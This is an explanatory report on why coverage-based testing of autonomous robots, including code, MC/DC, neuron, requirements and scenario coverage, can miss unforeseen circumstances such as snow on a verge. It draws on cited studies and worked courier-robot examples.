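# Coverage-based testing of autonomous robots: why it can miss unforeseen circumstances, and which combinations of test methods are proposed

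## What test coverage measures and what makes a circumstance unforeseen

Coverage-based testing is a way of deciding which tests to run on a system and when to stop. Engineers list the things that the tests must exercise, such as the statements of a program, the clauses of a specification or the kinds of weather that a vehicle may meet, and then measure how much of the list the tests have reached. The method was developed in software engineering, but it applies equally to autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and act in them without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones and some factory robots. Much of what affects how these robots perform lies outside their software, in streets, weather and other people's behaviour, and nobody has a full list of those conditions.

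*Situation coverage*, a University of York technical report by Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), illustrates the difficulty with two invented stories about courier robots. In one, a courier robot is driving through the suburbs, keeping to the speed limit and giving way to other drivers, when an ice-cream van comes round the corner with an object on its roof that looks roughly like a missile or a tank gun. The robot takes emergency evasive action, crosses the oncoming lane, mounts the verge and breaks through a garden fence. It is badly damaged, but nobody is hurt.

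The other courier is driving along a fast city road on a cold day, scanning for ice, when the cars ahead pile up. It finds a path off the road and across grass that should let it skid to a halt just short of a crowd of children in heavy coats, one of them holding a sledge. As it leaves the road, it adjusts its driving for grass, but the grass is covered in snow. Its wheels lock and it keeps sliding towards the children.

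Neither story points to a broken part or a crashed program. Alexander and his co-authors use the stories to argue that tests based on the robot's parts, its written requirements or scripted scenarios might all have missed these faults. They therefore propose measuring the coverage of situations as well.

### Why a test set needs a stopping rule

In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) compared 247 papers on robot testing with the theory of software testing, and describe a robot's input space as effectively infinite. The courier's speed, the angle of the sun and the position of each parked car can take any value in a range, so a tester who has run ten thousand cases can always think of another. Testing therefore has to stop before every case has been tried, and Zhu, Hall and May (1997) noted in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that software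 testing commonly stopped when money or time ran out.

A coverage criterion gives testers a less arbitrary stopping point. Zhu and his co-authors define it as a function *C*(*p*, *s*, *t*) of a program *p*, its specification *s* and a test set *t*. The simplest form returns true or false, and testing may stop when it returns true. The graded form returns the degree of coverage as a number between 0 and 1, and testing may stop when that number reaches a set threshold. For example, if the criterion is "execute every statement" and the threshold is 0.9, a team may stop testing a 1,000-statement program once its tests have run 900 statements.

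In the mid-1970s, as Zhu and colleagues recount, Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a test criterion strong enough that a program which passed would contain no errors. This required that a program either pass every test set satisfying the criterion or fail every one, and that for every error at least one of those test sets be able to reveal it. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties and turned to practical approximations.

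Some newer rules for when to stop testing add criteria besides coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), which deals with simulated tests of driving software, lets a campaign end when, over a recent window of runs, coverage growth and the number of newly found kinds of failure have both fallen below chosen tolerances, and when the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow enough. Runs spoiled by simulator faults must also be rare, and no required item may remain open. A campaign that keeps finding new kinds of failure must therefore continue, no matter how high its coverage is.

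### What the percentage counts

A coverage percentage is the share of listed circumstances that have been tested. Suppose the courier's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, an example that Alexander and colleagues also use. If the team tests it in all three, weather coverage is 100%. Snow is not on the list, so failing to test it does not lower the figure. If somebody adds snow to the list, coverage drops to 75%, although neither the robot nor the tests have changed.

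*A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) also points out that a test set can execute 100% of a program's code without checking a single result. Even for tests that do check results, *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) cites several studies that found a relatively poor correlation between code coverage and the ability to expose faults. Zhu and his co-authors said the relationship between meeting a criterion and software reliability was unclear. Nearly thirty years later, Chur and colleagues still treat coverage as an indicator of completeness that does not guarantee defects will be detected.

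Coverage figures below 100% are even harder to interpret. If the tests reach 80% of the code, the other 20% may be code that no input can reach or code that the testers neglected. Random tests also add less new coverage the longer they run, so when coverage levels off, there may be little left to cover, or what is left may be hard to reach by chance. Alexander and his co-authors concede in a footnote that it is "quite unclear" how much confidence to take from percentages under 100. Some percentages that would be useful to a safety engineer can't be computed at all. For example, nobody can calculate the share of the courier's faults that the tests have triggered, because nobody knows how many faults there are.

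A coverage figure records gaps in testing. If the box for icy weather has no tick, the team knows it has not tested the robot in those conditions.

### What a test examines, and by what standard

The *system under test* is the robot, or the part of its software, whose behaviour a test examines. When the courier is tested on a street with other robots, only the courier is the system under test. If a team instead feeds camera images to the courier's object recogniser alone, to see whether it labels an ice-cream van correctly, the recogniser is the system under test. Even if the recogniser passes, the team has not tested how the steering software would respond to a wrong label.

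A *test oracle* is the rule that decides whether the behaviour in a test was acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli and responses, though it may give no answer for some sequences. Judged against a hypothetical "ground truth" that is always right, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. In general, no oracle is both. An unsound oracle accepts some unacceptable behaviour, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, and an incomplete one can reject acceptable behaviour, which is a false alarm. If the courier's oracle contained only the rule "no contact with a person", it would pass the ice-cream van run, in which a heavy vehicle swerved across the oncoming lane and went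 through a fence. A rule against ever leaving the road would fail a courier that pulled onto the verge to let an ambulance by.

Testers of driving software therefore check several properties at once. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an oracle that gives a separate pass or fail for each safety property, performance property or traffic rule under test. For robots more generally, people still do much of this judging. *VISOR* (2026) describes the task as manual and time-consuming, and proposes giving video recordings of the robot to an AI model that handles both images and text.

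Every oracle depends on somebody's idea of correct behaviour, which may be wrong. *Verification* checks that the robot meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification and the resulting behaviour are right for the real world. Suppose the courier's specification lists tarmac, ice and grass, with a way of driving for each. When the wheels touch the verge, the courier drives as it should on grass, and verification succeeds. But the specification has no entry for snow, which Alexander and colleagues classify as a validation failure. A robot can also meet a detailed requirement and still fail the broader one behind it. Their report gives the example of a detailed requirement that a maximum-braking command must reach each wheel motor within 0.1 seconds of the robot detecting certain obstacles on a collision course. A courier on snow could meet this requirement, lock its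 wheels and still run into a child.

The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the developers intend the robot. The courier's might be paved city roads, speeds up to 50 km/h and no falling snow. Stating these limits reduces the number of conditions that tests have to cover. But the robot can still meet conditions that the statement doesn't account for, as the snow story suggests. The sky may be clear and the road dry while yesterday's snow still lies on the verge, and a crash ahead may force the courier off the paved road.

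Inside the domain, testers still have to sample. A team that tries one emergency stop on one lawn, ticks "grass" and moves on has accepted a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that all cases which a criterion counts as equivalent make the robot fail or succeed alike. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, state it formally for ordinary software. Divide the exhaustive set of tests into subsets *U*₁, …, *U*ₚ that together cover it. The hypothesis holds for a subset *U*ᵢ if, for every test τ in *U*ᵢ,

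the system passes τ ⇒ the system passes every test in *U*ᵢ.

If this is true of every subset, one passed test from each can stand in for the whole exhaustive set. Otherwise, a program can pass the chosen tests and still be wrong. Gaudel and Le Gall warn that such hypotheses are often too strong, and they propose splitting the subsets and running more tests. In their example, a specification for a collection of numbers, one rule about looking up a number splits into three sub-cases: the rest of the collection is empty, begins with that number, or begins with a different one. A tester could split the courier's "grass" in the same way into dry, wet and snow-covered grass, but only if they think of snow.

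Their theory also requires the program to be deterministic, so that it always passes a test it has passed once. Chur and colleagues note that sensor noise and variation in the motors make a robot's results vary from run to run. A courier robot that stops in time on one run may therefore fail the same test on the next.

### Four kinds of unforeseen circumstance

An unforeseen circumstance is a condition, combination or interaction that the designers and testers did not anticipate. This report distinguishes four kinds, because a test set can test one kind well and miss another.

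The simplest kind is the *unlisted factor*, something in the world that nobody listed. Snow is one for the courier, and the roof ornament is another, since someone had evidently told the robot about weapons but not about harmless objects that resemble them. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If the software has no logic for that manoeuvre and no requirement mentions it, nothing in the code or the specification will prompt a tester to try it.

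An *untried combination* is a set of factors that are all on the list but have never been tested together. The York report names rain, people in the way, patchy contact with a supervisor and a sticky wheel, and calls for testing these in combination. Five factors that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and twenty give 1,048,576. Varying how hard it rains would add more. Combinations can also make a tolerable weakness deadly. In another of the report's examples, a robot car that cannot tell people from lifelike statues goes into a skid and hits one pedestrian to avoid three mannequins.

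An *emergent interaction* arises only while the robot and others respond to each other. Hawkins and Alexander explain that other vehicles react to what the robot does, and their reactions change what the robot senses and does next. Suppose the courier slows down for a cyclist at a side road. The cyclist takes this as an invitation and pulls out, and the courier swerves to avoid her but heads for the same gap she has chosen. A coverage measure may already count the combination of courier, cyclist and side road as tested, yet the danger came from the order and timing of the moves. A test in which the cyclist follows a fixed path will not reproduce this exchange, because she does not react to the courier. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, for example, a test case consists of the vehicle's initial state plus the complete sequence of states of the moving objects around it.

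A *shared load or failure* affects many robots at once. For example, three hundred courier robots might rely on one mobile network and a handful of remote operators. If the network drops for ten minutes, each robot stops and asks for help, as designed. When the connection returns, the operators receive three hundred requests at once while the stationary robots block the streets. Testing one robot at a time would never show this. Software engineers look for such problems with load tests, which raise the demand on a system until it becomes unstable or unresponsive. Chur and his co-authors found no robotics paper that explicitly targets load testing, though they found some work on how robot systems scale as the number of robots grows.

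A single incident can involve more than one kind of unforeseen circumstance. Snow was an unlisted factor for the second courier, and it became dangerous only in combination with a pile-up ahead and a crowd beside the road.

### Why the absence of a supervisor matters

Unforeseen circumstances also affect ordinary software. A spreadsheet that mishandles an odd date shows a wrong figure or crashes, and the user often notices and corrects the error. A courier robot's wrong output moves a heavy vehicle, which may cause harm before anyone notices the mistake.

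A human driver would also have filled the gaps in the specification. Most adults recognise an ice-cream van and know how snow affects braking, so the makers of conventional vehicles never had to specify either. An autonomous robot has to respond adequately without a driver, which for Alexander and colleagues means reacting sensibly, or at least not disastrously, to whatever situation it gets into. Drawing on earlier work by Dogramadzi and colleagues, they observe that most of the hard situations arise more from "getting by" in the world than from the robot's mission, and that designers easily forget these situations or never become aware of them. For example, a designer thinking about how to deliver a parcel has little reason to think about sledges. Past experience is of limited help, because an autonomous robot's mistakes need not resemble those of a human or a traditional program.

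## System coverage: testing every part of the robot's software

System coverage is the fraction of the parts of the robot's software that the tests have exercised. In handwritten code, these parts are usually statements, branches or the conditions that control a branch. For a component that learns from examples, such as the courier's object recogniser, researchers have instead counted the units of a neural network.

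### From running each line to isolating each condition

Suppose the courier's program contains this rule:

**brake if *obstacle* and (*close* or *fast*)**

The rule contains one decision, whether to brake, which depends on three true-or-false conditions. *Obstacle* is true when something solid lies in the courier's path, *close* when the nearest object is within ten metres, and *fast* when the courier is travelling above 30 km/h.

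*Statement coverage* is the share of executable statements that the tests run. One slow run towards a nearby obstacle executes both the rule and the braking command, which brings coverage to 100%. But the courier would also pass this test if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", an error that would make it brake whenever it drove fast along an empty road. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) give a similar example in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* and call statement coverage a minimal requirement at best.

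*Branch coverage* requires the tests to follow every branch out of each decision. The avionics industry uses a slightly broader form, *decision coverage*, which also counts true-or-false expressions that do not split the program's path. For the braking rule, a second test on an empty road at low speed is enough, because the courier brakes in one test and keeps going in the other. Neither test involves high speed, so both would still pass if the programmer had left *fast* out of the rule.

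Testers could instead require each condition to be true in one test and false in another. Two tests can do this without the courier braking. In the first, it slowly approaches a distant obstacle. In the second, it drives fast past a parked van that is nearby but not in its path.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) combines these demands and also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so the braking rule needs four.

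| Test | *Obstacle* | *Close* | *Fast* | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | brake |
| 2 | false | true | false | do not brake |
| 3 | true | false | false | do not brake |
| 4 | true | false | true | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *obstacle*, tests 1 and 3 only in *close*, and tests 3 and 4 only in *fast*. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition can change the outcome on its own. Test 2 would expose the mistaken "or", and test 4 the missing *fast*.

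Testing every combination of n conditions would take 2ⁿ tests, which is eight for this rule and 1,024 for one with ten conditions. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical. However, MC/DC's smaller set of tests can miss mistakes. For example, a programmer might write the rule so that the courier brakes for an obstacle if the obstacle is close or the courier is fast, but not if both are true. All four tests would pass, with MC/DC at 100%, but the courier would fail to brake when speeding towards an obstacle a few metres away.

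### Circumstances that have no branch

Suppose the programmer has written the braking rule correctly and the courier drives onto packed snow. Ten metres may be a sensible definition of *close* on dry tarmac, but the courier needs much more room to stop on snow. The four tests still give 100% coverage. The program contains nothing about snow, so no unrun statement or untaken branch draws a tester's attention to it.

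As with the earlier list of weather types, coverage would fall if a programmer added a line of code for snow, but only a programmer who had already thought of snow would add one.

The same applies to the over-wide vehicle that Hawkins and Alexander describe. The courier's overtaking code might assume that every vehicle fits inside its lane. Overtaking a hatchback could run every line of that code, and overtaking a lorry carrying half a house would run the same lines. A coverage tool would count the two manoeuvres as equivalent, although the second might end in a collision.

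Writing extra tests from the code does not help either. According to official guidance quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and testers who start from the code tend to take its actual output as correct. For example, a tester who works out the expected results from the braking rule in the code will mark "no braking at 12 metres, low speed" as a pass, even on snow.

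### Do tests with high coverage find more faults?

Coverage might still be a good guide to faults in the code that exists. Gay, Staats and colleagues examined this in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, using seven systems. Four were parts of cockpit software from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, one described a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two came from an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. For each system they made 250 versions, each with one *seeded fault*, a defect put in on purpose, such as a wrong operator or variable.

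They then automatically generated tests that satisfied a chosen coverage criterion, and removed tests that added no coverage. For comparison, they drew random tests of equal total length. The results below are for MC/DC, with a test oracle that checked only the system's outputs. The last two columns give the median share of seeded faults found.

| System | MC/DC reached | Found by MC/DC tests | Found by random tests |
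|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 100% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 95% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 100% | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 100% | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Shuttle docking | 92% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, main control | 92% | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 91% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests found more faults than tests generated for coverage on all four cockpit systems. The gap was widest on the first display system, where tests generated for decision coverage found 59.2% fewer faults than random tests. Random testing did badly on the three non-cockpit systems, because much of their behaviour starts only after a specific sequence of inputs that random tests rarely produce. But the MC/DC tests also missed more than half of the faults on those systems.

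Many of the missed faults had in fact produced a wrong value inside the program. When the oracle checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the MC/DC tests for the first display system found 88.6% of the faults instead of 18.6%. Gay and his co-authors attribute much of the difference to *masking*, in which later code stops a wrong value from reaching the output. The braking rule shows how this happens if the programmer splits it over two lines:

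**danger = *close* or *fast***
**brake = *obstacle* and danger**

The courier behaves as before, but three tests now satisfy MC/DC: a close obstacle at low speed, a distant obstacle at low speed, and an empty road at high speed. *Fast* is true only in the third test, where the courier would not brake because there is no obstacle. If the programmer had left *fast* out of the first line, all three tests would pass unless somebody also checked the value of *danger*. The automatically generated tests in the experiment were prone to this problem because they were short and left most inputs at their default values.

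A stricter criterion, *Observable MC/DC*, requires each condition's effect to reach a value that the oracle checks. Tests generated to satisfy it found 90.5% of the faults in the first display system, against 83.5% for random tests of the same length. But generating these tests takes a lot of resources, and on the docking system the tool could meet only about 51% of the criterion's requirements.

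The two infusion pump systems also had ten real faults from development. Seven were in the main control software. When the oracle checked only outputs, a median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed on that software, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. The comparison is rough because a failed test does not identify the fault that caused it. The random tests also ran for longer, which gave wrong values more time to reach the output.

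Most of these real faults were omissions. For example, the software could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Gay and colleagues conclude that "code coverage cannot be expected to account for code that does not exist". Their seeded faults were all mistakes in existing code, so the main results may overstate how well coverage-based testing finds omissions like the courier's missing snow rule.

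In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random selections from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs, with between 3 and 3,000 tests in each selection. They measured each selection's coverage and the share of seeded faults it found, then calculated the rank correlation between these two measures. The correlation equals 1 if selections with higher coverage always find more faults and 0 if there is no such tendency.

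Selections with higher coverage usually found more faults, but they also contained more tests. When the two researchers compared only selections of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. For a date-and-time library it dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For a library that handles Microsoft documents it fell less, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage added little, since the selections ranked in almost the same order under statement coverage, decision coverage and a measure similar to MC/DC.

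Six years later Holmes co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not fix the number of tests in this way, partly because doing so can hide a real relationship. If nearly all selections of a given size detect a fault, coverage and other measures have little variation to explain. For one real fault, 91% of the selections containing a tenth of the available tests detected it, so the correlation could not exceed 0.56. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each selection on thousands of seeded faults rather than one real fault, so the same limit may not apply to their figures.

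In an experiment on 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues built test sets by adding only tests that increased coverage. These sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. But when the researchers reduced a fault-detecting set while keeping full coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. Coverage was therefore useful for choosing which tests to add, but a poor basis for deciding which to remove.

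Gay and his co-authors reached a compatible result. When they started with random tests and used coverage only to select among them, the selected tests found up to 13% more seeded faults than random sets of equal size. All three teams studied conventional programs, none of which had to interpret street scenes.

### Why avionics standards still require MC/DC

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires MC/DC for the most critical software. Hayhurst and her co-authors explain that its predecessor, DO-178B, based its coverage requirements on the software's safety level. Levels A to C required statement coverage, levels A and B also required decision coverage, and only level A, the most critical, required MC/DC.

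The standard also requires engineers to write tests from the requirements, and check that every requirement has tests, before they measure how much of the code those tests have run. They must then explain any code that has not run. A requirement may lack a thorough test, or the code may do something that no requirement mentions. For instance, the courier might still contain a warehouse model's code for reversing away from pallets. No street requirement would lead to a test of that code, but a coverage measurement would show that it had never run. Engineers must write any additional tests from requirements too.

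Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in a safety-critical role "extremely flimsy". They cite Baker and Habli, who used seeded faults to show weaknesses in test sets that complied with DO-178B. Alexander and colleagues still defend requiring MC/DC because it is only one part of a broader safety effort, and several weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong claim. They note that testing alone cannot justify a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, but it can contribute to much stronger claims.

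This defence depends on teams using coverage as the standard intends. Gay and colleagues worry that a team with a tool that generates high-coverage tests will simply run it, and note that the recommended order relies on the tester's honesty. The defence also depends on other parts of the safety effort covering what MC/DC misses. If the courier's requirements also leave out snow, tests written from them will have the same gap as the code.

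### Neuron coverage for learned components

A tester can set *obstacle* to true or false by hand when testing the braking rule. On the road, a neural network must determine this value from camera images. Training adjusts the connections between the network's many small computing units, called neurons, until its answers match a large set of labelled examples, so programmers don't write its rules line by line. The surrounding code performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can run nearly all of it.

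*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage* as a way to measure what happens inside the network. For a set of tests *T* and a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test in *T*) ÷ (total number of neurons).

The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reached neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% in three networks. The paper also compared neuron coverage with line coverage for ten random inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thoroughly the tests examined a network.

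*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, but the two differ. A programmer writes each branch to do something specific, whereas a neuron produces a number on a continuous scale, and the tester chooses the threshold above which it counts as active. An output just over the threshold counts the same as one a hundred times larger. The network's answer also depends on many neurons together, so tests can activate every neuron without trying most of the combinations that lead to different answers.

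This measure is no better than code coverage at revealing unforeseen circumstances. If the courier's recogniser was trained without pictures of snow, it will still give a snowy verge some label, possibly using neurons that pictures of sand or pale concrete have already activated. If so, the snowy picture does not increase coverage, whether the label is right or wrong.

Later criteria divided neuron behaviour more finely. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) describes one that splits each neuron's normal range of outputs into segments and counts how many segments the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the normal range. Researchers also adapted MC/DC by treating neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation for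 one such version grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a network with ten times as many neurons needs a hundred times as much computation.

Doubts about the original measure appeared within two years. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage. In one of *DeepXplore*'s networks, 10,000 digits reached only 57.7%, which suggests that the figure depends heavily on the network and on how the tester measures it. The 2019 paper also reported unusual behaviour that testing revealed only after coverage had reached 100%, when neuron coverage could no longer help a tester choose the next input.

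Yan and colleagues compared two methods of finding defects in neural networks. The coverage-driven method alters images to activate more neurons. The gradient-based method calculates which small changes to an image would most increase the network's error, then makes them. The researchers found the coverage-driven method less effective both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated and extended the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

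Yang and colleagues found that retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had uncovered, even when they restricted the coverage-driven method to similar kinds of image change. The two methods may therefore expose different weaknesses. If so, a team that dropped the coverage-driven method because it finds fewer defects could miss some that the gradient-based method does not address.

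More recently, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* proposed replacing the count of active neurons with a criterion based on how densely the outputs of whole layers are distributed, to account for both common and rare behaviour. But *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that this criterion is unreliable. Running the same tests in a different order can change the score, and the score has no known upper limit, so a team could not use a target such as 90% to decide when to stop testing.

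Researchers are still studying neuron coverage, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria* extends this work to large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. For driving software, the *WM-Cov* stopping rule combines coverage with evidence about the failures that tests find.

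## Requirements and scenario coverage: testing what the designers wrote down

Requirements coverage is the fraction of the written requirements that testers have checked the robot against. Scenario coverage is the fraction of a chosen set of scripted event sequences that they have run. Neither depends on how the code is built, so both can expose some omissions that system coverage misses. If the courier's requirements mention snow and the programmers forgot about it, the robot should fail a test based on that requirement.

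Most of the early research on coverage for self-driving vehicles used requirements or scenario coverage. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 125 publications dated up to August 2019 and kept the 26 that used some form of coverage. Twelve used requirements coverage, eight used scenario coverage and six used situation coverage, the measure that the York report proposes. These counts partly reflect the reviewers' judgement, because they had to infer the coverage criterion for 12 of the 26 publications, which never named one. Twenty-three of the 26 relied on simulation alone.

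### From one safety requirement to a set of tests

Suppose the courier's safety team starts with the high-level requirement that the courier must not hit a person. No test can check this directly, because it covers every street and every pedestrian. The team therefore breaks it down into derived requirements, each specific enough to test.

| Derived requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Detect a person in the courier's path from 25 metres away | Place a dummy 25 metres ahead, by day and by night |
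| Deliver the braking command to every wheel motor within 0.1 seconds | Time the command in ten emergency stops |
| Brake from 30 km/h to a halt within 8 metres on dry tarmac | Brake on a dry track |
| Brake from 30 km/h to a halt within 12 metres on wet tarmac | Brake on a flooded track |
| Brake from 30 km/h to a halt within 15 metres on grass | Brake on a mown field |

If the courier has gone through all five tests, requirements coverage is 100%. If the team skips the field, coverage is 80%, and the empty cell beside the grass requirement shows what is missing. Requirements also help testers judge a single test, which Alexander and colleagues consider adequate if it triggers the requirement and leaves enough time to observe the result.

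The table has no row for snow. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* needs a braking distance of about

*d* = *v*² ÷ (2*μg*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures how well the tyres grip. Suppose *μ* is 0.35 on grass and 0.2 on packed snow. From 30 km/h, the courier then needs about 10 metres on grass, comfortably within its requirement, but about 18 metres on snow. If it leaves the road 16 metres from a crowd and relies on the 15-metre figure, it will hit somebody. Yet the team has no untested requirement to find, because a requirement that nobody wrote leaves no empty cell in the table.

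Automating test generation doesn't remove this problem. *STADA* (2026) presents a tool that generates driving tests from formal specifications and measures how much of those specifications the tests cover. An earlier method measured coverage using individual scenes, but this tool also handles requirements about how events unfold over time. One such requirement would be that a courier robot that has stopped for a pedestrian must stay still until she reaches the pavement. The tool may find cases within a written requirement that a tester would overlook, but it can't generate tests from a requirement nobody wrote.

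### When testers and programmers make the same mistake

Hiring testers who have never seen the code may not catch such gaps, because the testers may share the programmers' assumptions. If both groups picture the courier only on tarmac and grass, the tests will be weakest where the program is faulty. Alexander and colleagues raise this concern and cite a well-known experiment on how independently people make mistakes.

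In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson examined N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. People write several versions of a program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently, so that one version's failure on an input would make the others no more or less likely to fail on it.

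Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 versions on a million more test cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

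The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect only about 127 such tests. The statistical test gave a *z* value of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

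Some of the shared mistakes resemble the courier's missing snow rule. The program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and some students checked the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame these errors on the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

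Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that UCLA's more disciplined process had produced few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also reported that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion using 20 other programs. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk, later described the correlation of faults between versions as still debatable.

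This evidence is indirect for robot testing. The experiment compared programmers with each other on one small problem and did not measure whether testers overlook the same cases. Knight and Leveson thought testers probably do, citing Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

In their figures, a single version failed on average on about 700 tests in a million, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. Separate testers may therefore catch many of the programmers' mistakes, but fewer than if the two groups' mistakes were independent.

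Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again because large language models have made programs cheap to write. The lower cost removes one objection to the method but does not make the versions fail independently.

### Looking for missing requirements with hazard analysis

Besides testing, safety engineers use hazard analysis to find missing requirements. They search systematically for ways the system could cause harm and turn what they find into new requirements. If someone on the courier team asks what could go wrong on the verge in January, the team may add a row for snow to the table.

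The usual hazard analysis methods work less well for robots, according to Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*. Analysts typically start with an early list of what the system is supposed to do, so they find hazards connected with its job. One published analysis of a robot that can cross a room by itself to help people stand up recorded hazards from the robot's normal operation, but none from other things that might be in the room. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that researchers had little reason to look further because they tested such robots in mock homes without most real-world hazards.

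The team, based at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, developed *Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis* (ESHA) to fill this gap. Analysts work through a set of guide-words, each naming a kind of feature the robot might meet, whether or not it is related to the robot's job. For each kind, they ask how an encounter could cause harm and record the answer in a table. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) uses the example of a robot waiter. Its designers will naturally think of customers, tables and drinks, and the survey is meant to make them also consider holes in the floor, children and guide dogs. Analysts can then derive a safety measure and at least one test scenario from each hazard.

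The original guide-words sorted objects by how they would appear to the robot's sensors, for example as points or lines. The developers reasoned that an open environment has no boundary, so they could only build a complete list by starting from the boundary of the robot itself. But they never derived the guide-words formally, and Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that the set has not been proven complete. They looked for a formal classification of things and events to replace it, but found none with all the properties they needed.

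Even a complete set of categories would not guarantee that every hazard is found. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that hazard analysis can aim to identify every *type* of hazard, but engineers must supply the specific instances from their own knowledge and intuition. An analyst who has only worked in Singapore, for example, might list "wet leaves" under ground surfaces but not think of "snow". For this reason, Alexander and colleagues doubt that a purely manual method can overcome its users' assumptions about what will be difficult.

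The work also multiplies when analysts consider combinations of features, such as a guide dog beside a hole in the floor. By 2021 the developers had applied ESHA only to small or partial problems. Workshop participants generally liked it, but most were robotics researchers and students, not safety engineers. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 also addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction.

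### How to calculate scenario coverage

A scenario describes how events develop from one scene to the next, such as when a car ahead changes lanes. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently, so coverage figures from different teams may not measure the same thing. Engineers commonly describe scenarios at three levels of detail.

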